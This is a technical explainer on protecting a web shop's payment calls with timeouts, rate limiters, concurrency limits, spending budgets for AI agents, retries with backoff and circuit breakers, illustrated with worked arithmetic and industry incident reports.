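The shop cannot use the 4-second timeout with its 100 slots. It has to weigh lost sales against spare capacity when choosing among the other three. The 2.5-second timeout may well be the best choice if traffic never rises much above 30 purchases a second, but at 60 a second it would need 150 slots.

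A timeout based on a latency percentile can be too short in some situations. Amazon measures latency inside its own data centres and advises adding a reasonable worst case for the network when calls cross the internet, as the shop's do. It also advises some padding when nearly all answers take the same time. If every answer took between 0.20 and 0.22 seconds, a timeout of 0.22 seconds would let every normal call finish, but a slowdown of 0.05 seconds at the provider would cut off all of them. If the checkout then retried them all, the extra load could turn a small delay into an outage.

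The measurements also have to include slow calls. If the shop already has a one-second timeout, its records contain no responses that took longer, so the 99.9th percentile will look lower than it is. The provider's webhooks can help identify the missing calls. If a webhook reports a successful charge for an order marked unknown, the timeout probably cut off a successful call.

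## Rate limits, concurrency limits and spending budgets

A checkout whose timeouts all work can still send the payment provider too many calls. On an ordinary day it sends 33 a second (30 charges and three fraud checks), under the provider's cap of 50. A flash sale, a thief testing stolen cards or a loop in the agent's code can push the number over the cap, and the provider then rejects genuine customers' charges along with the rest. The shop's proxy can count the calls and hold back the excess, but some ways of counting can still let the shop exceed the cap.

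### The token bucket

Stripe gives each of its users a token bucket. Every request takes a token out, new tokens drip in at a fixed rate, and Stripe rejects a request that finds the bucket empty. The algorithm has two settings, the refill rate r and the capacity b. Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, gives pseudocode that comes down to a few lines:

```python
class TokenBucket:
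    def __init__(self, r, b):
        self.r, self.b = r, b
        self.tokens, self.last = b, now()

    def allow(self):
        t = now()
        self.tokens = min(self.b, self.tokens + self.r * (t - self.last))
        self.last = t
        if self.tokens < 1:
            return False
        self.tokens -= 1
        return True
```

The bucket starts full. Each call to `allow` first calculates how many tokens have accumulated since the previous call, so refilling the bucket doesn't require a background process.

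In any T seconds, the bucket lets through at most b + rT operations. To prove this, pick any stretch of T seconds and let n be the number of operations the bucket allows in it. When the stretch begins, the bucket holds at most b tokens. Refilling adds at most rT more, and adds less if the bucket is full for part of the time, because `min` discards the surplus. Each of the n operations removes one token, and the number of tokens never falls below zero, so the operations cannot remove more than the bucket held and gained:

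n ≤ b + rT

The proof doesn't depend on when the calls arrive, so the bound holds for a runaway loop as well as for ordinary customers. A program can reach the bound by using b tokens at once after an idle period and then using each new token as soon as it appears.

Suppose the operators set r to 50, to match the provider's cap, and b to 20, to allow for short peaks. The bucket can then let through 20 + 50 × 1 = 70 calls in one second, and the provider will reject 20 of them. To stay within the cap in every second, r + b must not exceed 50. With r = 40 and b = 10, at most 50 calls can leave in one second, but the sustained rate falls to 40. If the shop grew to 45 calls a second, this bucket would refuse about five calls a second that the provider would have accepted.

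Allowing exactly 50 calls also leaves no room for calls that bunch up in transit, which the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* attributes to momentary congestion. Lowering b to 5 would give the shop a margin of five calls.

When no token is available, the proxy can refuse a call or make it wait. Suppose only 60 purchases arrive, all at the same instant. Ten charges leave immediately and the other 50 leave at 40 a second, so the last waits 1.25 seconds. If the one-second timeout includes the wait and the provider takes 0.2 seconds, about 42 charges finish in time. About eight more reach the provider too late for the shop to receive the answer, so those customers may pay for orders that appear to have failed. The limiter can prevent this by calculating each call's wait and immediately refusing any call that cannot finish before its deadline.

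### Fixed and sliding windows

A simpler limiter, called a fixed window, counts the calls in each second and resets to zero when the next second begins. It can let through twice its limit in a short burst. With a limit of 50 calls per second, for example, it allows 50 calls in the last tenth of one second and 50 more in the first tenth of the next, which is 100 calls in a fifth of a second.

At each call, a sliding window counts the calls made in the previous second. The exact version stores the times of the last 50 calls and blocks a 51st within the same second. Guan calculates that for a million users, each limited to 100 requests per window, the stored times take up 800 megabytes, compared with 16 megabytes for token buckets. These figures cover only the numbers themselves, and a real database would need more space. The shop has one provider and one cap, so it would store only 50 call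 times. The exact window is therefore probably a better choice than the bucket for this limit. The bucket is better suited to a cap on purchases per visitor, which needs a separate count for each visitor.

In *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, Desgats describes how Cloudflare estimates a visitor's recent requests using only the counts for the current and previous windows. Suppose the limit is 50 requests a minute, and a visitor made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit. Of 400 million real requests, this method wrongly allowed or refused 0.003%.

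The estimate assumes that the previous window's requests arrived evenly. If the checkout sent 50 calls in the last tenth of one second and 25 more in the first half of the next, the estimate would be 50 × 0.5 + 25 = 50, but 75 calls would have gone out within one second. Attackers rarely time their requests to a website this way, and a few extra requests do it little harm. The estimate is less suitable for a cap that the provider enforces strictly.

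| Method | What the limiter stores | Most calls it can let through in one second |
|---|---|---|
| Token bucket, r = 50, b = 20 | 2 numbers | 70 |
| Token bucket, r = 40, b = 10 | 2 numbers | 50 |
| Fixed window, limit 50 | 2 numbers | 100 |
| Exact sliding window, limit 50 | up to 50 times | 50 |
| Estimated sliding window, limit 50 | 2 numbers | just under 100 |

The length of the window also matters. Let's Encrypt, which issues the free certificates that many websites need for encrypted connections, used to limit most requests by the week. Frank (2025) reports in *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates* that subscribers could use up a week's allowance in moments by repeating the same request, and then could not get a certificate for days. Let's Encrypt switched to an algorithm from telephone networks that works much like a token bucket but stores only the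 time when the next request is due at the steady rate. Subscribers now regain capacity gradually, and a refusal can include the exact time to wait. Some programs keep sending requests anyway. Frank reports that "zombie clients", which repeatedly request certificates for expired or misconfigured domains, made nearly half of all attempts to order one.

### Limits on calls in progress

A rate limit restricts how often calls start, regardless of how long they last. If the provider slows down, 30 purchases a second are still within a limit of 40, but unfinished calls accumulate in the worker slots. A concurrency limit caps the number of calls in progress. Once the cap is reached, it refuses new calls until an earlier one ends.

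The table shows the effect of allowing the checkout 20 charges in progress at a time. It leaves out the fraud checks and assumes the calls have no timeout.

| Provider's response time | Slots busy without a limit | Slots busy with a limit of 20 | Purchases refused each second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 second | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 seconds | 90 | 20 | about 23 |
| never answers | 100 after 3.3 seconds | 20 | 30 |

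The concurrency limit adapts to a slowdown without anyone having to notice it or change the setting. By the slot formula, the number of calls it admits per second is the limit divided by the response time. At 0.2 seconds it would admit 100 calls a second, far more than the shop makes, and at one second it admits 20. The other 80 slots stay free for the basket and the order history.

By the same arithmetic, the concurrency limit allows 100 calls a second, twice the provider's cap, so it cannot replace the rate limit. It cannot replace the timeout either. Without a timeout, 20 calls that the provider loses while it is hanging still occupy all 20 places after it recovers, and the shop can take no payments until somebody restarts the service.

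Holding back calls also helps the slow service. Little's law treats arrival rate and response time as independent, but Brooker (2018) points out that response time tends to rise with the number of requests in progress. He adds that most real systems complete less work once contention passes some point, and AWS's *Using load shedding to avoid overload* reports the same from Amazon's load tests. An unlimited queue only hides the problem for a while. Kleiman (2023) describes how the queue and the delay grow until every request times out, and eventually the program runs out of memory.

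Stripe, for example, allows each user 20 requests in progress at once. In the month when its rate limiter rejected millions of requests, its concurrency limiter rejected 12,000. Before Stripe added the concurrency limiter, users' simultaneous requests regularly overloaded its most resource-intensive endpoints, and some users added to the load by getting impatient and retrying. Stripe also reserves part of its capacity for critical work. If it sets aside 20% for creating charges, less important requests, such as listing old charges, get a 503 error once they fill the other 80%. The shop could do the reverse and reserve some slots for requests other than payments, which is in effect what a limit of 20 on payment requests does.

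A good concurrency limit depends on the other service's normal response time, which changes. Some companies therefore use limiters that adjust themselves by comparing current response times with a reference. Uber's *Cinnamon Auto-Tuner* explains why a standard algorithm of this kind worked in steady tests but was not good enough in production. If the limiter records its reference time under light load, the reference is too low for normal load, and a service that handles many kinds of query has no single normal response time. For a shop with one provider, a fixed limit of 20 is easier to check.

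### One limit across several servers

Suppose the shop runs four copies of its proxy, so that one can fail without stopping sales. As with copies of a wrapper, their separate limits add up, so if each copy has r = 40 and b = 10, together they allow 200 calls in a second. The operators can divide the limit by giving each copy r = 10 and b = 2, which allows 4 × 12 = 48. But if one copy receives 15 of the 33 calls a second, it rejects about five while the others have spare capacity. If a fifth copy starts automatically to handle a busy day, the total rises to 60 and exceeds the cap.

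*Global rate limiting*, from the documentation for the widely used open-source proxy Envoy, describes a remedy in which each copy regularly reports its load and receives a share of the total. Alternatively, all the copies can use a single counter, often in Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory.

A shared counter can lose counts in the same way that `lowdb` can lose a deposit. In Guan's example, two requests that arrive together both read the counter at 31 and both write 32, although the correct total is 33. A coding agent could easily write the counter update as a read followed by a write, and the code would pass any test that sends one request at a time. The remedy is to read, compare and update in one step that no other request can interrupt. Redis can run a small script this way, and GitHub (2021) moved its limiter's logic into such scripts for this reason.

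Copying the counter to a second machine partly protects it against a crash. Redis confirms each write before copying it, so if the first machine fails in between, the second takes over without the latest counts, and the shop may briefly send more than 50 calls a second. Guan argues that this is worth accepting to keep a rate limiter available. The shop would get a few 429 errors.

Cloudflare decided against one central counter for its global network because every request would have had to wait for a reply from a distant server, and every data centre would have depended on that counter. Desgats explains that each data centre counts separately, which works because one visitor's traffic normally reaches the same data centre. The servers update the counts in the background and check only whether a block is in force, so an attacker can briefly exceed the limit before the block starts. Envoy can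 also combine local and shared counting, with a coarse token bucket in each proxy that absorbs large bursts before they reach the shared counter.

### When the limiter itself fails

If the shared counter becomes unavailable, the proxy must either let calls through or refuse them. Stripe advises letting them through (failing open), so that a bug in the limiter or a Redis outage doesn't affect customers' requests. It also advises keeping a switch to turn limiters off.

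Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that caps how much each developer in a company can spend on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Before each request, the gateway looks up the developer's spending in a database and waits at most two seconds for the answer. If none comes, it lets the request through by default (fails open), which Anthropic says keeps a database outage from stopping everyone's work. Operators can make it block the request instead (fail closed) to guarantee that no spending goes unmetered.

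A limit that fails open is not enforced while the fault lasts, and the fault may come just when the limit is needed, because a flood of requests also puts load on the counter. The shop can probably accept this for the provider's cap, since the provider enforces its own limit and failing open has no effect when traffic is normal. Instead of failing open, each of the four proxies could also fall back to its own bucket with a quarter of the provider's limit. For its cap on purchases per visitor, the shop might prefer to fail closed during a card-testing attack.

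How long a proxy waits before treating the counter as down also matters. If the shop copied the two-second wait, every purchase during a counter outage would hold its slot for 2.2 seconds, and 66 slots would be busy even though the limiter fails open and the provider is healthy. A 0.05-second timeout on the check would reduce that to 7.5 slots.

### A dashboard that flooded its own service

Companies usually aim rate limits at outsiders, but their own programs can cause the same damage. On 12 September 2025 the dashboard where Cloudflare's customers manage their settings suffered an outage of 75 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) traced the trigger to a bug in the dashboard, which sent far too many calls to an internal program named the Tenant Service. The dashboard uses React, a library for building web pages, and React's `useEffect` function runs a piece of code again whenever a value on a list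 changes. In simplified form, the mistake would look something like this:

```js
const query = { scope: "all" };
useEffect(() => { loadOrganizations(query); }, [query]);
```

The first line creates a new object every time the page redraws. React treats a new object as a change even if its contents are the same, so the call to the service runs on every redraw instead of once. The code looks correct, and one person trying out the page probably wouldn't notice the extra calls.

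Cloudflare blames the outage on the combination of the dashboard bug and an update to its Tenant Service. It released the faulty dashboard at 16:32 UTC, and the Tenant Service coped until 17:57, seven minutes after engineers began installing the new version. Many of the company's other interfaces also failed, because the Tenant Service helps decide whether a request is allowed. When engineers restarted the service, every open dashboard tried to log in again at once and overloaded it a second time.

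Adding capacity brought the other interfaces back to 98% availability by 18:17 but did not restore the dashboard. A patch at 18:58 made things worse. Cloudflare put a global rate limit on the service at 19:01 and withdrew the patch at 19:12, and the dashboard recovered. Because the two changes came so close together, it is unclear from the timeline how much the rate limit contributed. Cloudflare did not say whether an AI tool had written the faulty code.

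A limit on each user would probably have suited this failure better than a global one. A global limit refuses both useful and repeated calls, so a customer still gets a broken page if it refuses the one call they need. A small bucket per user lets the first calls through and refuses the repeats. Cloudflare's engineers also found it hard to distinguish retries from new requests, which delayed the diagnosis, so the company has since been adding a label to each call to tell them apart.

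### Budgets for programs that call AI models

A rate limit caps the speed of spending but not the total. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with an incident from late 2025 in which two of a team's four research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The team learned of the loop from a $47,000 bill. Spending averaged about $3 a minute, which few rate limits would stop.

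Model providers charge mainly by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. These tokens are unrelated to those in a token-bucket rate limiter. Ye and Tan propose that whoever starts an agent should give it a contract with seven parts, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). Most of the examples below are theirs.

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, input | what the agent receives | a code repository and the number of a pull request |
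| O, output | the form and minimum quality of the result | a summary and a list of issues, with at least 80% of issues correctly identified |
| S, skills | the tools the agent may use | code execution, but no payments |
| R, resources | a separate cap for each resource | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds, $5 |
| T, time | a start and a longest duration | ten minutes from the start |
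| Φ, success | weighted conditions and the score that counts as success | every item processed, accuracy above 95% |
| Ψ, termination | events that end the contract | any cap reached, time up, cancellation, an unrecoverable error |

An active contract ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. A monitor outside the agent can enforce R and T by counting, and it can enforce S if every tool call passes through it. O and Φ are harder to enforce because checking, for example, whether a summary found 80% of the issues takes judgment.

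When one agent delegates work to others, the budgets it hands out must not total more than its own. An agent with 100,000 tokens and three helpers might keep 10% in reserve and give each helper 30,000. Unused tokens return to a common pool. Without a limit on the total, each helper could stay within its budget while the group used several times what its owner intended.

### What the experiments found

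Ye and Tan tested the contracts on 70 programming problems, running each problem once with a contract and once without. One agent wrote a solution, and a second ran it against tests and either approved it or asked for a revision. Both agents used small models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite.

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | 6 rounds | 3 rounds, 50,000 tokens |
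| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 42 of 70 (60.0%) | 37 of 70 (52.9%) |

The 90% drop in tokens is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0007). The drop in success might be, since a gap at least that large would appear about 13% of the time if the contracts made no difference (p = 0.13). But the contracts may still have reduced success, and a loss of five solutions out of 42 would matter to most users. Even so, the agents with contracts used about 6,500 tokens per problem solved, against about 58,000 without.

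However, the experiment does not show how much of this came from enforcement, because the agents with contracts also had prompts that stated their budget and how much remained, and they had half as many rounds. The prompts probably accounted for much of the reduction, since the number of calls fell by half while the tokens per call fell by about four fifths. Having fewer rounds explains part of the drop in tokens per call, because later rounds tend to carry a longer history.

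The cap of 50,000 tokens had no effect because no run reached it. The variance of token use among the runs with contracts was 10.1 million, and a single run of 50,000 tokens would have raised it above 30 million. Separating the effects of the caps and the budget prompts would require one group with caps but no budget prompts, and another with prompts but no caps.

A second experiment tested delegation, with a researcher, an analyst and a reporter working in turn on 50 topics. Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule on delegated budgets, but the monitor checked the rule when it handed out the budgets, which only required adding three numbers. Agents can still spend more than their budgets. In one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. Ye and Tan recommend a reserve of 10 to 15%, which on a budget of 100,000 tokens would not cover this overrun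 of 16,000.

An overrun like this is possible because the monitor can count a call's tokens only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but can't stop a single large call from exceeding the budget. Providers let the caller cap the length of each answer, and Ye and Tan mention this as a way to limit token use. A strict monitor could use this cap to check the worst case before each call. If an agent has used 36,000 of its 40,000 tokens and requests a call with a 3,000-token prompt and an answer of up to 2,000, the monitor refuses, because the total could reach 41,000. This rule would have kept the agent from reaching 56,000. However, the monitor would also refuse some calls that would have fit, and if several agents share a budget, it would have to reserve the worst case in one uninterrupted step, as with the shared counter.

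Two smaller experiments show how limits can help and hurt. On 24 crisis-communication tasks, contracts reduced token use by 23% with no significant change in quality, and one agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own drafts and never submitted anything. On 50 logic puzzles, a mode with a 30-second timeout and no extended reasoning solved 70%, while one with a 90-second timeout and moderate reasoning solved 86%. In the 30-second mode, 26% of attempts timed out, so the time limit may account for most of its failures.

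### What model providers enforce

Model providers now sell some of the enforcement that Ye and Tan found missing from agent software. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes the strongest example, a spending limit for agents that run on Anthropic's platform. The customer sets the limit in dollars, and the platform checks the cost so far before each model request. All parallel threads of a session share one budget. When the session reaches the limit, it pauses with its files intact, and the customer can resume the work by raising the limit.

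Requests already under way still finish after an agent reaches its spending limit, so each thread can overshoot by one request. In an example from *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), an agent with web search and a $0.10 limit stopped at $0.12. With 20 threads the overshoot could be 20 times as large, so limiting concurrent threads would also keep spending closer to the budget. Avilla then raised the limit to $5, and the agent finished its report for $1.83, about 18 times the original limit.

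The budget covers one session, so a program that starts a new session every hour with a limit of $20 can spend $480 a day without exceeding it. Anyone with permission to update the session can also raise or remove the limit, so the agent must not have that permission.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a softer control, a countdown of tokens that the model can follow while it works, and calls it a "soft hint, not a hard cap". The countdown is useful because a model that can pace itself may finish with a summary instead of stopping halfway. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task. The enforced limit is the maximum length of each answer.

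OpenAI's spending limits have changed. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI*, quoted the company's promise to reject requests above a project's monthly cap. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes different wording, under which requests continue after the budget runs out, and complains that the company had made the feature worse. OpenAI's *Spend limits* now describes both a spend alert, which lets traffic continue, and a hard limit, which rejects further requests with a 429 error. Spending can slightly exceed the hard limit because it takes effect after a short delay.

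Google's delay is longer, at about ten minutes for a cap on a project's spending, and the customer pays for the excess, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. *~$500 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a customer's post on Google's forum, describes charges that reached €1,006.55 in May 2026 despite a €600 limit, after somebody else had apparently used the project's key. Exceeding the limit by that much in ten minutes would have required spending about €41 a minute, so either the key was in very heavy use or the cap acted later than Google says. Both are good reasons to add a limit closer to the program.

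Tools that sit between agents and models can provide a budget. Docker lets developers set several budgets for an agent, in money, tokens or time, and stops the whole run when any of them runs out. LiteLLM, a gateway for model calls, adds up a session's costs after every call and checks the total against the session's budget before the next, according to its *Agent Iteration Budgets*. The counters expire after an hour by default. If the hour starts with the first call, a loop with a $5 budget could spend $5 every hour, or $1,320 over eleven days, which is far less than $47,000 but 264 times the configured budget.

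## Retries and circuit breakers

A rate limit caps a program's calls regardless of their cause. When a service is failing, many of the extra calls are retries, and if the service is overloaded, each retry adds to the load.

### Failures worth retrying

A retry makes sense only if the same request could succeed a little later. AWS's *Retry behavior*, the manual for the libraries that programs use to call Amazon's cloud, sorts errors on this basis. The libraries never repeat a request that was malformed or lacked permission. After a dropped connection or a server fault, they wait at most 0.05 seconds before the first retry. If the service refused the request because of a rate limit, that wait can be as long as one second, which gives the service time to free some capacity.

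For the checkout, the same rules look like this:

| What happened to the charge | Should the checkout retry? |
|---|---|
| The bank declined the card, or the request was malformed | no |
| The connection dropped, or the provider returned a 503 error | yes, after a short wait |
| The provider returned a 429 error | yes, after a longer wait |
| No answer came before the timeout | yes, but only with the same idempotency key |

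HTTP status codes don't always show whether a request is worth retrying. In principle, codes in the 400s mean that the request is at fault and codes in the 500s mean that the server is. But some AWS services report a timeout with a 400 code, so the libraries check the more specific error name first. The Amazon Builders' Library adds that large systems take time to copy new data between their servers. If the shop creates a customer record and charges it immediately, the server that receives the charge may not have the record yet, so the charge can fail as invalid and then succeed a second later.

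A three-attempt retry loop that catches every kind of error submits a declined card three times. The customer sees the same message as after a single attempt, so the mistake is easy to miss.

### How retries multiply

Suppose the checkout tries each charge up to three times. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the average number of attempts is 1 + p + p², and the purchase fails only if all three attempts fail, which has probability p³. The table does not include the fraud checks.

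| Share of attempts that fail | Calls to the provider each second | Purchases that still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.3 | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 33.3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 1 in 8 |
| 100% | 90 | all |

At a failure rate of 10%, retries cut the failed purchases from three a second to about two a minute, while adding three calls a second. When every call fails, retries triple the load to 90 calls a second, well above the provider's cap of 50, and no purchase succeeds. The table also overstates the benefit of retries, because failures caused by overload aren't random and become more likely as more calls arrive.

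Several layers of a system may each retry independently. If the checkout, the provider's client library and the proxy each make three attempts, one purchase can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls, and the shop can send 810 a second. In an example from the Amazon Builders' Library, a customer's request passes through five services before it reaches a database. If each service makes three attempts, the load on the database can grow 243-fold, and it is then unlikely to recover.

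Amazon usually retries at only one layer. If that is the top layer, each retry repeats work that the layers below had already finished. A coding agent asked to make one file more reliable may have no sign that another layer already retries.

Software for building AI agents also adds layers of retries. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several, including a plugin for Google's agent toolkit that retries a failed tool up to three times. If the tool's client library makes three attempts per run, one tool call by the model can lead to 12 requests (four runs of three attempts), and the model may then call the tool again.

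### Backoff and jitter

Exponential backoff doubles the wait before each retry, usually up to a maximum. It gives a struggling service more time, but it does not separate clients that failed together. Suppose four clients, A to D, lose their connections at the same moment, and the recovering service takes 0.05 seconds per call and rejects any other calls that arrive during that time. If all four wait one second, then two, then four, then eight, their retries coincide. Jitter, a random element in each wait, spreads the retries out. In the right-hand column, each client waits a random time of up to one second.

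| Seconds after the failure | Clients retrying in step | Clients retrying out of step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | | A succeeds |
| 0.35 | | B succeeds |
| 0.61 | | C succeeds |
| 0.88 | | D succeeds |
| 1 | A succeeds, B, C and D fail | |
| 3 | B succeeds, C and D fail | |
| 7 | C succeeds, D fails | |
| 15 | D succeeds | |

The random times are a typical draw, since in about half of all draws none of the four calls overlap. When two calls overlap, one client has to retry.

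AWS uses this formula, in which the first retry is number 0 and the base is 0.05 seconds for temporary faults and one second for rate limits:

wait = random number between 0 and 1 × the smaller of 20 seconds and (base × 2^retry number)

According to Google's report on a June 2025 outage, reposted by its customer Ventrata, the programs that check requests to Google's cloud services restarted together in one large region and overloaded the database they all read from. The programs had no randomized backoff, and the region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully.

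Backoff delays retries without reducing their number. If the provider is down for a minute and every purchase makes three attempts, the shop soon sends 90 calls a second with or without pauses, because retries for earlier purchases arrive together with first attempts for new ones. Backoff helps if the fault ends before the retries arrive.

### Retry budgets

A retry budget limits the total instead. If the shop caps retries at 10% of its ordinary calls, it sends at most 30 + 3 = 33 calls a second, however badly the provider is doing. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, describes a simple way to do this. Brooker is an engineer at AWS. Each successful call puts a tenth of a token in a bucket, and each retry takes out a whole one. While few calls fail, there are enough tokens for every retry. Put together with the earlier rules, the checkout's charge might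 look like this:

```python
def charge(order, deadline):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            result = provider.charge(order.card, order.total,
                                     key=order.payment_key,
                                     timeout=min(0.3, deadline - now()))
            budget.add(0.1)
            return result
        except TemporaryError:
            wait = random() * min(20, 0.05 * 2 ** attempt)
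            if attempt == 2 or now() + wait >= deadline or not budget.take(1):
                raise
            sleep(wait)
```

A declined card raises a different error, which ends the loop immediately. When the provider fails completely, no successes refill the bucket, so retries stop once it is empty and the load falls back to 30 calls a second.

Amazon added a bucket of this kind to its client libraries in 2016. Under the current rules, which customers still have to switch on, the bucket holds 500 tokens. A retry after a temporary fault removes 14, and a call that succeeds first time returns one. If the shop's provider used these rules, retries would stop after about 35 during a complete failure. AWS says the bucket starts to drain when about 22% of requests fail, which fits faults that occur at random on each attempt. If the same purchases fail on every attempt, each one uses 28 tokens,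 so the bucket starts to drain once about 3.5% of purchases are affected.

AWS's retry budget normally applies to one copy of the client library, so it doesn't cover other copies or a retry loop that a coding agent writes around the library. The shop's proxy could enforce a budget for all of them if it can read the calls, because a repeated idempotency key marks a retry. The proxy's ordinary rate limit keeps calls under the provider's cap, but it doesn't distinguish first attempts from retries.

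### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a service down after the original fault has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, named this pattern and illustrated it with cases from years of running large systems. In a metastable failure, a temporary event overloads a system, and the system's response keeps it overloaded.

Suppose the provider's maximum capacity is also 50 calls a second. It queues any excess instead of rejecting it and processes the queue in order, including calls that have already timed out. Processing a retry takes as much work as processing a new call. The provider freezes for five seconds and then resumes at full speed. The checkout times out each attempt after one second.

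| | One attempt per purchase | Three attempts per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Calls waiting when the provider resumes | 150 | 360 |
| New calls each second while every call times out | 30 | 90 |
| The queue after that | empty within 7.5 seconds | grows by 40 calls a second |

With three attempts, a call that arrives just as the provider resumes waits 7.2 seconds, but its sender gives up after one second. Every call fails, each failure leads to more calls, and the queue keeps growing. The provider is busy the whole time and may be charging cards, but no customer gets an answer. A freeze of one second would have done no lasting harm, because only about 30 calls would have been waiting.

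Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a condition that rules this out. If retries are the only thing that makes matters worse, a system always recovers as long as its normal load is below

capacity ÷ the largest factor by which retries can multiply the load

With three attempts, the threshold for the shop's provider is 50 ÷ 3, or about 17 calls a second, and the shop sends 30. A 10% retry budget raises the threshold to 50 ÷ 1.1, or about 45. A system above its threshold can run for years without trouble, but a large or long enough fault can cause a lasting outage. Operators often accept this risk because running below the threshold means paying for capacity that is usually idle.

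Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect with a MongoDB database running on three servers. A client sent about 6,200 writes a second, with a three-second timeout and up to four retries each. They then cut the main server's processing power by 80% for ten seconds. The database did not recover in the 500 seconds they observed. The client's attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, of which only about 600 succeeded. The database recovered by itself when the cut lasted nine seconds, when it was 78%, or when the client sent 30% fewer writes, so a test with the nine-second cut would not have triggered the failure.

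They also searched hundreds of public incident reports, found 21 probable metastable failures, and added one from Twitter, where some of them worked. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations and included at least 4 of the 15 major outages at AWS in the previous decade. Retries sustained 11 of the 21 public cases, and the longest, at IBM, lasted over three days. Many of the reports were vague, so the researchers had to use judgement. They also looked for signs such as growing retries, so the search may have favoured that cause. Brooker pointed out in a review of the 2021 paper that the pattern was not new. Control engineers and hospital planners had long known of similar failures.

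Engineers most often ended these outages by cutting the load. In the shop's case, if somebody noticed after a minute, about 2,760 calls would be waiting. The provider could clear them in about 140 seconds if the shop switched off retries, or in about 55 seconds if it stopped all calls.

The provider may have a better remedy. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a server that can handle 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. Its clients repeat unanswered requests every four steps indefinitely. A long enough surge left the server permanently overloaded, largely because it spent its time on repeats of requests it had already served. Exponential backoff removed the failure, and so did serving first attempts before retries, which added no delay. In the shop's example, this order would let the provider clear the first attempts as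 quickly as if there were no retries. But only the provider can reorder its queue, and the result comes from a simplified model.

### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker stops the calls automatically. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* with popularizing the idea. A breaker has three states. Here, the breaker opens after 10 failures among the last 20 finished calls and stays open for ten seconds.

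| State | What happens to a call | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | it goes to the provider, and the breaker records the result | 10 of the last 20 calls failed: the breaker opens |
| Open | it fails at once, without reaching the provider | ten seconds pass: the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | a few test calls go to the provider, and the rest fail at once | the test calls succeed: the breaker closes; one fails: it opens again |

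Suppose the provider hangs at time 0, the checkout has a one-second timeout and no retries, and the six calls already in progress still get their answers. No call can fail in the first second, so the breaker can't react before then. Failures then arrive at 30 a second, and the tenth comes at about 1.3 seconds. By then the checkout has sent about 40 calls, of which 10 have failed and 30 are still waiting. Within another second, those 30 also time out, and no slot is waiting for the provider.

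At 30 purchases a second, the breaker adds little to the timeout, which already limits the busy slots to 30. At 120 purchases a second, the shop would need 120 slots with the timeout alone, more than it has, and the breaker would free nearly all of them within about two seconds. Customers also get their error immediately. The operators can put the breaker in the proxy, which can block every call and so enforce the refusal period.

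The breaker's ten-second open period can block more purchases than the fault itself. If the provider hangs for only two seconds, a shop with just a timeout loses about 60 purchases, while a shop that also has the breaker loses about 340, because the breaker keeps refusing calls for more than nine seconds after the provider has recovered. Microsoft suggests starting with an open period of a few seconds and lengthening it if the failure continues. Polly, the .NET library, can include the remaining time in the error it returns, so the program can tell the customer when to try again.

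### The case against breakers

The main objection to circuit breakers in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022) is that large services usually fail only in part. Brooker's example is a database split into three shards, or groups of servers, which hold names from A to H, I to R and S to Z. If a convention for people called Aaron overloads the first shard, calls about Jane and Tracy still work. A breaker that opens blocks those calls too, while one that stays closed gives the overloaded shard no protection.

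The shop has the same problem if the provider spreads cards over three shards and one fails. Without a breaker, 10 purchases a second fail and 20 succeed. Only a third of calls fail, which is below the threshold of 10 failures in 20 calls, but about 9% of all sets of 20 calls would reach it by chance. At 30 calls a second, the breaker would probably open within several seconds, and the shop would then lose all 30 purchases a second.

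A rule of 50 failures in the last 100 calls would make such accidents rare. The breaker would then take about 2.7 seconds to open after a complete hang, and the checkout would send about 80 calls in that time. A separate breaker for each shard would work better than either rule, but the shop would need to know how the provider divides its cards. Brooker argues that clients mostly shouldn't know this, and the provider could change the division at any time.

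Breakers are also hard to test. The Amazon Builders' Library objects that they introduce "modal behavior", meaning that the system behaves differently during a failure than in normal operation, and that they can lengthen recovery considerably. The code for the open and half-open states runs only when something is wrong, like the error handlers that agents' tests often miss. Microsoft mentions using machine learning to adjust thresholds automatically. This may suit changing traffic better, but it would make it harder for operators to predict when a breaker will open.

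A third difficulty is that a breaker, like a wrapper's rate limit, normally counts only the calls in its own copy of the program. With four copies of the checkout, each makes 7.5 calls a second, and its breaker opens after 2.3 seconds instead of 1.3. If the shop ran 30 small copies that each handled one purchase at a time, each breaker would need ten timeouts from its own copy, which would take about ten seconds. A breaker in one shared proxy avoids this delay, but a false alarm then blocks calls from every copy.

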